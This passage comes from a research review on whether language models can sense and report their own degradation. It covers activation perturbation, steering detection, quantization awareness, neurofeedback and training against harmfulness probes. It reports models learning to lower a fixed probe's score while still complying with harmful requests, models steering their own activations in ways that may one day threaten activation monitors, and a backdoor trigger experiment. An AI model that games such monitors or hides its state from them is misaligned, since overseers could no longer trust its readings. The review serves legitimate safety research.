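Random disturbances avoid this dispute because they have no meaning that could put a word in the model's mouth. They also resemble damage more closely. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. While a model processed a chosen sentence, they disturbed the output of every attention module and MLP, in one of two ways. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each number. Dropout sets each number *h* to zero with probability *p* and otherwise replaces it with

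*h*/(1 − *p*),

which keeps the average the same. With *p* = 0.5, about half the numbers vanish and the rest double.

When the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked the model which one, every model reached at least about 80% accuracy if the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. To check that the models weren't simply picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked questions such as which sentence was about animals. Always picking the disturbed sentence would have been right half the time, but at moderate strengths the models were right more than 95% of the time.

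The team then gave the models a single sentence and asked whether a perturbation had occurred. When there was no perturbation, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest perturbations that still left the models able to answer simple questions, most answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 96% for noise. Under the same perturbations, most of the models hardly ever agreed that an English sentence was in French.

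OLMo 3.1 32B located disturbances well but rarely answered "yes" when asked about a single sentence. An analysis of its training stages showed that DPO had made it less likely to say "yes" when uncertain, without making it less sensitive. Like Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it had more information than its answer showed. Its base version already located disturbances better than chance, so this ability seems to begin earlier in training than the detection of injected concepts.

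Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two Qwen models became more accurate at telling dropout from noise as the disturbances became stronger. One of them, Qwen3-32B, strongly preferred the answer "dropout" whatever had happened. When the labels were replaced with the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it had almost no initial preference and correctly identified noise up to 87% of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. The researchers cannot fully explain how the models connect the disturbance with the right word.

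In other experiments, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues replaced the concept vector with random noise of the same length, and the model became hardly more likely to say "yes". The results probably differ because Fornasiere and colleagues caused more disruption by disturbing both components of every layer.

### Training models to report their own state

Training can make models detect steering much more reliably. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts to report whether a concept had been injected and to name it, then tested them on 121 other concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. No model gave a false alarm in the main test without injections, although Gemma 2 9B had false-positive rates of 4% to 6% in a further test of injection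 positions.

The trained models detect a particular kind of interference, not abnormal activations in general. The training data included random vectors that the models had to reject, and Gemma rejected 94% of such vectors in testing. It still detected concept vectors from other extraction methods if they pointed in nearly the same direction as those in training, but only 1% to 3% of them when the cosine between the two was about 0.29. A model trained this way would probably miss damage that moved its activations in an unfamiliar direction.

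The training itself also damaged the models. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 83% to 13%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before. All five models tested for resistance to steering became easier to steer towards wrong answers, so detecting the steering didn't help them resist it.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, October 2026) describes training models to report states that occur in normal operation. Proprioception is the sense of the body's position and movement. One task uses mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative subnetworks, or experts. The model has to identify which expert a given layer ranked highest for a given word. A random guess among 256 experts is right 0.4% of the time, and the text of the conversation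 doesn't contain the answer. Geiping reports that models can learn this and similar tasks, such as reporting how uncertain they were about the next token, without becoming less capable.

Researchers have also trained models to report a probe's value, but an expert's number comes directly from the model's computation and needs no fitted classifier. Geiping recommends computing the correct answers from the current version of the model throughout training. Answers recorded earlier would describe a state the model no longer has, just as an old probe reads activations that have changed since it was fitted. Such a report could supply one of the two readings needed to detect a decline, but it wouldn't tell the model the earlier value.

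### Why a lasting change is harder to report

In the injection experiments, the model's weights stayed intact. Fornasiere and colleagues also left the instructions and the question undisturbed, so the model could compare the disturbed sentence with normal processing in the same prompt. Let *f* be the computation that turns a text *x* into an activation, and *r* the later computation that turns the activation into a report. After an injection of strength α along **v**, the report is

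*r*(*f*(*x*) + α**v**).

After fine-tuning or quantization it is

*r*′(*f*′(*x*)).

Changing the model's weights may alter every activation, including those for the question, so nothing in the conversation shows what normal processing was like. The model's only record of its earlier activations is whatever training left in its weights, which have now changed. The model also uses these weights to produce its report, so the damage may affect its ability to recognise or describe what has changed.

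Models can sometimes describe a disposition they acquired through fine-tuning. Lederman and Mahowald cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking. Those models were describing their current disposition. To report a decline, a model would also have to know that it used to be more cautious.

A "yes" to a question about fine-tuning may also have a different cause. In some prompts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told Qwen that someone might have fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. With the explanatory document, Qwen distinguished trials with an injection from those without one with 84% accuracy, compared with 70% when the prompt correctly described a change to its activations. Qwen evidently couldn't tell a temporary change to its activations from a lasting change to its weights.

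### Asking quantized models about their precision

Quantization is a convenient test because researchers know exactly what they have changed. *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization* (Poon and Xu, 2025) reports that many models can detect that they are quantized, especially if the prompt includes reference examples. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) objects that those examples revealed the answer and that the study did not compare the models' accuracy with guessing.

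Izawa and colleagues asked four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and what their bit-width was. They used 240 questions that differed in wording or order, and tested the models at 16, 8 and 4 bits with several quantization methods. The answers at 8 bits were much like those at 16. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B answered more often that it was quantized, but the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied greatly between quantization methods. Even the unquantized models' answers about their own precision were unreliable.

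Some patients with anosognosia become more aware of their condition after watching videos of themselves. Showing the models their own earlier answers brought no consistent improvement. The researchers fed text from the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions into the unquantized model and trained a linear probe on its activations to identify which version had written it. The probe was right less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The text therefore held little evidence of quantization, which helps explain why seeing it did not consistently help the models.

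By contrast, when each version processed the same prompts and the probe read that version's own activations, the probe's accuracy rose to nearly 100% after the first quantized layer and stayed above 80% in later ones. The models therefore contained the information even though they couldn't report it.

The probe had an advantage over the model because it was trained on labelled activations from all three versions, while each version of the model has access only to its own. The probe also detects precision, not loss of ability. Quantizing to 8 bits often does little harm, and in Duan's tests quantization barely affected the accuracy of frozen safety probes. An alarm based on the probe could therefore go off when nothing important has deteriorated.

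Izawa and colleagues then trained a single LoRA adapter on all three versions together. The training prompts were identical across versions, so the adapter could learn the right answers only from differences in the activations. Afterwards, the models stated their bit-width correctly for every question template, including 20 that were left out of training. But when asked whether anything was abnormal, the 16-bit models also said "yes" more often than before.

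The skill didn't carry over to other ways of quantizing a model. Models compressed to 8 bits by an unfamiliar method answered "16-bit", and accuracy fell sharply even when the researchers changed only how many weights shared a scaling factor. Training on two methods didn't fix this. The adapter had learned to match particular activation patterns to particular answers. Izawa and colleagues suggest having a model memorise the pattern of its unquantized state and report departures from it. This would give the model the baseline it lacks, but they haven't tested the idea.

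### Adapters that describe fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models can also learn to describe their own changes with the help of an adapter. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) use similar methods. Researchers make many versions of one model, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They train a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour when added to it. They then test whether the adapter also works on versions it was not trained on.

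Whether this counts as self-report is partly a matter of description. If the original weights are *W*, the fine-tuning adds δ and the adapter adds *A*, the combined weights are

*W* + δ + *A*.

Because the order of addition makes no difference, one can say that the adapter lets the fine-tuned model describe itself. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* points out that one can equally call *W* + *A* a separate interpreter that takes δ as its input.

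In those experiments, the researchers had deliberately taught the behaviour that the model was to report, whereas degradation is usually a side effect. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that others had published for various purposes. They measured how much more or less readily each version complied with 13 categories of harmful requests, such as fraud and cyberattacks, than the original model did. They then trained adapters to report the change.

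They compared a standard LoRA adapter with their own design, DAIA, and with a probe on the same models' activations. The probe was either linear or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. The table gives the average of accuracy and macro-F1 over both models for predicting the direction of the change, either alone or together with its size.

| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
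|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Asking the fine-tuned model directly | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| DAIA | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing. Both adapters did much better, but the probe outperformed both on familiar models and new categories. It also scored slightly higher than the standard adapter when the models and categories were both new. On new Gemma models and new categories, DAIA predicted the direction of the change with 51.9% accuracy, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 51.0%. Only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set, so small differences between methods mean little. Unlike a probe, an adapter also gives a written account of the change.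 Both adapters produced better accounts than the unaided models, although the quality fell for categories missing from their training.

DAIA also provides some evidence that a comparison with the original model helps. At each adapted part of a layer, it receives the output of the original weights and the contribution of the fine-tuning as separate inputs. On new Qwen models and new categories, its macro-F1 for predicting both direction and size was 32.5. When it received only the sum of the two inputs, the score fell to 17.5, about the same as random guessing. The standard adapter, which doesn't receive the inputs separately, still reached 26.4, so an explicit comparison isn't strictly necessary. DAIA also requires the fine-tuning to be stored separately from the original weights, so it can't make this comparison if a developer has merged the two and discarded the original.

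## Giving the model its own probe reading, or training it on that reading

The adapters that describe quantization or fine-tuning learn to report a change without receiving any measurement of it. Feedback gives the model that measurement, either in its prompt or as a training signal. Geiping points out that developers normally train language models without any explicit mechanism that lets the models observe their own internal functioning, although such feedback makes systems more robust in control engineering.

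### Learning from examples what a reading means

In neurofeedback experiments, people watch a live measure of their brain activity and try to change it. The measure might be a fear score, shown while they look at pictures of spiders. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to seven Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

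They used short first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour from a dataset called ETHICS. For each sentence, they averaged the activations **x**ₜ at one layer over all *T* tokens and measured the average along a chosen direction **w**:

*a* = **w**·(**x**₁ + … + **x**_T)/*T*.

The researchers labelled each sentence 1 if *a* was above the median and 0 otherwise. They then gave the model a prompt with up to 256 labelled sentences, described the labels as scores for the "activation of your brain", and asked it to label a new sentence. They didn't tell the model which direction the labels came from.

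One direction came from a logistic regression on the dataset's moral labels. The others were principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, numbered from most variation to least. Most of these components had little relation to the morality direction and no obvious meaning.

Llama 3.1 8B labelled new sentences more accurately as the number of examples grew. It did best on the morality direction, where its accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, and fairly well on the principal components, especially the early ones. But its accuracy stayed far below that of a logistic regression with direct access to the activations, so the activations contained much more information about each direction than the model's answers did.

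Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to move their own activations towards a given label. The effect was larger when a model wrote its own sentence than when the researchers supplied one, and it generally grew with model size. To see how precise this control was, they divided the effect on the intended direction by the average effect on all the directions they measured. The ratio was above 1 for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 to 512. They conclude that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions, a small part of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

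These limits matter for degradation because damage might move a model's activations along a direction that hardly varies between ordinary texts. If so, the results suggest that the model would have trouble learning from examples to track that direction.

### Whether the text alone explains the result

The model may have been classifying the sentences rather than its activations. If the labels come from a morality probe, a reader with no access to the model could notice that sentences about cheating get a 0 and sentences about helping get a 1, and continue the pattern. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

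A linear probe trained on the average of the input embeddings, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels for the first principal component about as well as the language model did, or better, with the same number of examples. The results for other principal components were similar.

The researchers shuffled the moral labels at random before fitting the logistic regression for the morality direction. The labels in the prompt still came from each model's activations, but along an arbitrary direction that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell to nearly what they would get by always giving the most common label.

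Shuffling comes closest to settling the question, because a model with general access to its activations should also be able to learn an arbitrary direction. The result is strong evidence that the original success didn't require such access. The models may still have it, because an arbitrary direction may account for little of the variation between sentences, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models have trouble reporting such directions.

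Singh and colleagues state as a general condition for this kind of experiment that the text should carry little information about the label and the activations should carry a lot. No unaltered model can meet this condition literally, because the text and the weights together determine the activations and therefore the label. In practice, the condition has to mean that a simple classifier can't recover the label from the text. A stricter test keeps the text the same and changes the activations.

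*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models received a false statement that contradicted a fact they had learned, such as a wrong capital for France, and predicted how strongly the true and false answers were each present in their activations. Injecting a representation of the false answer changed the predictions, even though the text stayed the same.

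Singh and colleagues are not convinced. They gave linear probes only the input embeddings of either the two answers or the false answer and the subject of the question. For the true answer in Llama 3 70B, the probes were right 49% to 50% of the time and the language model 46%. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 42% of the time. They also object that the injection shows only that the representation influences the model's output, as many representations do in ordinary processing. They raise a similar objection to the injection tests described earlier, because some models also classified strange instructions in the prompt as tampering with their activations.

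A stricter test is easy to set up for degradation, because researchers can give a model the same sentences before and after the damage. There is then no clue in the text about which version is answering. The quantization experiments used this design, and the models couldn't reliably state their own precision, but nobody gave them a probe reading.

Two later studies apply the same idea to controlling activations. In *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model outputs the same sentence every turn and then receives a probe's score between 0 and 100. Nothing in the conversation reveals what the probe measures, so the model would need access to its own activations to raise the score reliably. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports that three of ten models showed small but significant control when the sentence was fixed. When the models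 could write freely, imitation of patterns in the prompt explained at least part of the effect. The paper concludes that this ability may not yet threaten activation monitors, but that researchers should track it.

### Self-ratings and probes over a conversation

The neurofeedback experiments taught models what a label meant. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested whether a model's untrained ratings of its own state agree with a probe's readings. They had Llama 3.2 3B hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user on everyday subjects such as meal planning and sleep. After each turn, the model was asked to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so earlier ratings couldn't influence later ones.

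The probes were difference-of-means directions. To find them, the researchers had the model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. They took each probe's reading from the model's last answer, before asking it for a rating.

The digits that the model actually wrote were nearly useless. On average, the ratings took between 1.1 and 3.9 distinct values out of ten, depending on the state. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used the probability *P*(*i*) that the model gave to each digit *i* and calculated the expected rating:

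*E* = 0·*P*(0) + 1·*P*(1) + … + 9·*P*(9).

A model might give the digit 7 a probability of 0.9 and the digit 8 a probability of 0.1, and later 0.6 and 0.4. If it always writes the most likely digit, it writes 7 both times, but the expected rating rises from 7.1 to 7.4. The table compares the expected rating with the probe. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the observations have the same order on both measures.

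| State | Rank correlation, all turns | Variation explained, all turns | Rank correlation, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | 54% | 0.55 |
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | 48% | 0.52 |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | 31% | 0.65 |
| Focus | 0.40 | 12% | 0.26 |

The first-turn correlations matter because two unrelated measures that both rise over a conversation would still correlate across turns. Three of the four first-turn correlations were statistically significant, the exception being focus. Random directions gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17 over all turns. In Llama 3.1 8B, the expected rating explained up to about 93% of the variation for some states, and the results partly held in Gemma and Qwen models.

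A pleasant conversation could raise both the probe's score and the rating, even if the model had no access to its own state. Comparing with random directions doesn't rule this out, because those directions are unrelated to the mood of the conversation. Steering is better evidence, because it leaves the text unchanged. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the model along a probe's direction, the rating moved as they had predicted. But steering towards "happy" might make a high happiness rating more likely even if the model isn't monitoring its state, much as injecting a concept makes the model more likely to output that concept's name.

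Over the ten turns, the expected wellbeing rating rose while the probe's reading stayed flat, and the impulsivity rating fell while the probe showed no clear trend. Martorell and Bianchi suggest that the ratings may capture something a single probe misses. But the ratings might equally drift for reasons unrelated to the state, so a change in them is weak evidence that the internal reading has changed. An ordinary user would usually see no change, because calculating the expected rating requires access to the output probabilities.

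### Where to keep the reference, and who interprets the alarm

None of the studies found so far had a model use a probe to detect its own lasting degradation. The neurofeedback and self-rating experiments left the model's weights unchanged. The experiments that did change the weights, through quantization or fine-tuning, didn't give the models a probe reading. The case for this kind of self-monitoring therefore rests on reasoning about how it would work.

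To compare a model's probe readings before and after an update, somebody has to keep the probe's weights, the layer and token position it reads, a fixed set of test prompts, and the earlier version's readings with their noise floor. The model's own weights are a poor place to store these values because the update changes those weights. Reference values in the prompt remain available after an update only if someone supplies them again in each conversation. A file outside the model is safest because changes to the model's weights don't affect it, although the stored probe can still become inaccurate as the model changes.

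Ordinary software can also compare the new reading with the old one and give the model the result, such as a fall of four times the reading's noise floor. The model then has less to interpret than if it received only a score.

The model remains a weak point if it has to pass on the warning. As an invented example, suppose that a probe catches 90% of cases of degradation and that the damaged model relays 60% of the alarms it receives. The operator then learns of

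0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54,

or 54% of the cases. If the software had alerted the operator directly, the figure would have been 90%. The model could make up some of the loss by noticing cases that the probe missed, but if it reported a quarter of those, the total would rise only to 56.5%.

The damage may also affect how often the model relays an alarm. If the probe caught 90% of both mild and severe cases, but the model relayed 80% of alarms after mild damage and 20% after severe damage, the operator would learn of 72% of mild cases and only 18% of severe ones. A test on a healthy model would not reveal this difference. If the healthy model relayed 95% of simulated alarms, the operator would estimate an overall detection rate of about 86%.

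A damaged model can also mistake normal probe readings for alarms, so it is better to send the alarm straight to the operator and give the model a copy. The model can use the copy to answer more cautiously or hand over a task, but detection doesn't depend on the model interpreting the reading correctly.

To test whether the model uses its copy of the reading, researchers need to give both true and false readings to damaged and undamaged versions of the model. Suppose a damaged model hands over 70% of its tasks when it receives an abnormal reading and 68% when it receives a normal one. The reading makes almost no difference. If an undamaged model also hands over 70% of its tasks after a false alarm, it is using the reading but has no way to check it. An outdated probe could then make an undamaged model needlessly cautious after a harmless update.

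*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report interventions on their activations, and it takes two precautions that would be useful here. It first checks that a linear probe can detect the intervention, because a model's failure to report an intervention is uninformative if the intervention left no readable trace. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also includes a model trained to report such interventions, which shows that the test can detect successful reporting.

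### Training against a harmfulness probe

Developers can also use a probe's reading to train the model. A model may learn to produce answers that merely look safe, which might be harder if the training also depends on its activations. But a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law, so training on the probe's reading risks making the probe less reliable.

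*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares fixed probes with probes that the researchers kept refitting as the model changed. For harmfulness, it used a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals the researchers had removed by ablation and a Mistral 7B model that had never learned to refuse. The probe scored every token of the model's own answers, with positive scores meaning "harmful". For a single probe with score *s*ₜ at token *t*, the training minimised

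*L* = (1/*T*) Σ max(0, 1 + *s*ₜ) + β*L*_KL.

The first term is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. *L*_KL penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on harmless prompts, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

With a fixed probe, the first term fell to zero, but the models still complied with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, a measure of how harmful the answers are, stayed above 0.40, so the reading no longer gave information about the behaviour it was meant to improve.

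In the other version of the experiment, the researchers updated the probe after every training step, using the model's current activations on the same labelled texts. This substantially reduced harmful answers. The model versions they selected kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

Training with updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On 100 prompts that put the model under pressure to contradict what it had said it believed, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes that flagged a token if any probe did. With only 100 prompts, the differences between types of probe are uncertain.

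The researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch to test whether the properties were still detectable after training with updated probes. For harmfulness, the new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For honesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. A new probe could also detect harmfulness after training against a fixed probe. The information remained in both cases, but only the updated probes were still useful for guiding training.

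The new probes were tested on labelled texts from the same source as their training data. Their accuracy shows that the trained models still distinguish the harmful texts from the harmless ones, but not that a probe would detect every harmful answer the models might write.

Despite their low probe scores, the selected models also rarely refused harmful requests, with explicit refusals making up at most 1% of their responses. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Other responses had no useful content or became incoherent, especially in the Mistral model. A test that counted only harmful answers would show an improvement but not this loss of competence.

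*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, another study from ICML 2026, reports much the same pattern. It compares a fixed probe with one updated from its previous weights and one fitted from scratch at every step. Both kinds of refitting reduced harmful answers considerably and lowered general performance modestly, and new probes still separated harmful from harmless activations at every layer. The two studies are too similar in design for the second to count as independent confirmation.

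Refitting the probe makes degradation harder to measure. Each refit changes the probe's weights and offset, so a score of −1 may not mean the same thing today as it did last month. Training also pushes the scores towards a chosen value, so a low score afterwards is partly a result of the training itself. To compare versions, a developer therefore needs test prompts and a probe that were not used in the training, as well as tests of the model's answers.

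### The toxicity study

A fixed probe doesn't always fail so badly. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to respond less offensively to toxic online comments. They used the probe in two ways and kept it fixed in both.

In one experiment, the model generated five responses to each comment, and the researchers used the probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. In a comparison run, they picked the pairs with a text classifier instead. In the other experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the training loss as a penalty.

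The table shows the share of toxic responses and the AUROC of three kinds of probe after training. Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probe used in training | Probe kept out of training | Probe refitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
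| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After DPO, the probe used to choose the pairs still ranked responses well. Detection was worst after DPO with the text classifier, even though that run never used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe rewards the model for keeping the distinction the probe measures. When training used the penalty instead, the probe used in training lost a little accuracy, and refitting it restored that accuracy.

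The study had only one training run for each method and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. The penalty appeared to reduce toxicity from 38% to 35%, but this difference of three responses could easily be chance. Wehner and Fritz describe their results as noisy.

The toxicity and harmfulness studies may have had different outcomes because training pushed harder against the probe in the harmfulness study. DPO used the probe only to choose between finished responses, so it never adjusted the model directly to lower the probe's score. The fine-tuning penalty did adjust the model directly, but the model was also being trained to predict text, and training made only one pass through 10,000 comments. In the harmfulness study, lowering the score was the main aim of training.

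The studies also measured failure differently. An AUROC of 0.942 doesn't show that the old threshold still works. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered both groups' scores but left their order mostly intact, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

### Using a probe to limit safety loss

A probe can also help prevent degradation during fine-tuning without becoming the target. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use a risk estimate *r* between 0 and 1 to decide how far each batch of training examples may change the model. The training loss is

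*L* = (1 − β)*L*_task + β*L*_KL, where β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)*r*.

*L*_task rewards the model for imitating the training examples, and *L*_KL penalises it for departing from the original model. With β_min = 0.1 and β_max = 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.05 gives β = 0.14, so the model learns mostly from the examples. A risk of 0.95 gives β = 0.86, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

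The risk estimate can come from a linear probe or from a separate language model that judges the answers. The probe reads the frozen original model's activations at the last token of a request. This avoids two of the problems with self-monitoring, because fine-tuning can't make the probe outdated and the model being fine-tuned doesn't interpret the reading.

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models, each with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The figures below are the share of harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning.

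| Training | Range over the five models |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% to 8.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.3% to 97.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning with fixed settings | 4.3% to 14.0% |
| Risk-dependent penalty | 1.7% to 9.1% |

Constraints that don't depend on a risk estimate provide most of the protection, and adding the estimate brings a smaller benefit. The main results are reported without specifying whether the probe or the language-model judge supplied the estimate, so they can't be credited to the probe alone.

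The method preserves a model's existing behaviour, whether good or bad. In a backdoor test, the training data answered ordinary harmful requests with refusals, but gave harmful answers to requests containing a trigger phrase. The risk-dependent penalty reduced the success rate of attacks using the trigger on Llama 3.1 8B from 92% to 4%. But the penalty also limited how well the two Qwen models learned to refuse. Before training, they complied with 17% and 19% of ordinary harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to about 3%, while training with the penalty lowered it only to 12% to 13%.

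Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can also make a model less safe. A probe that estimates risk from the request gives these examples a low score, so the penalty stays near its minimum and the probe adds little protection against this accidental degradation.
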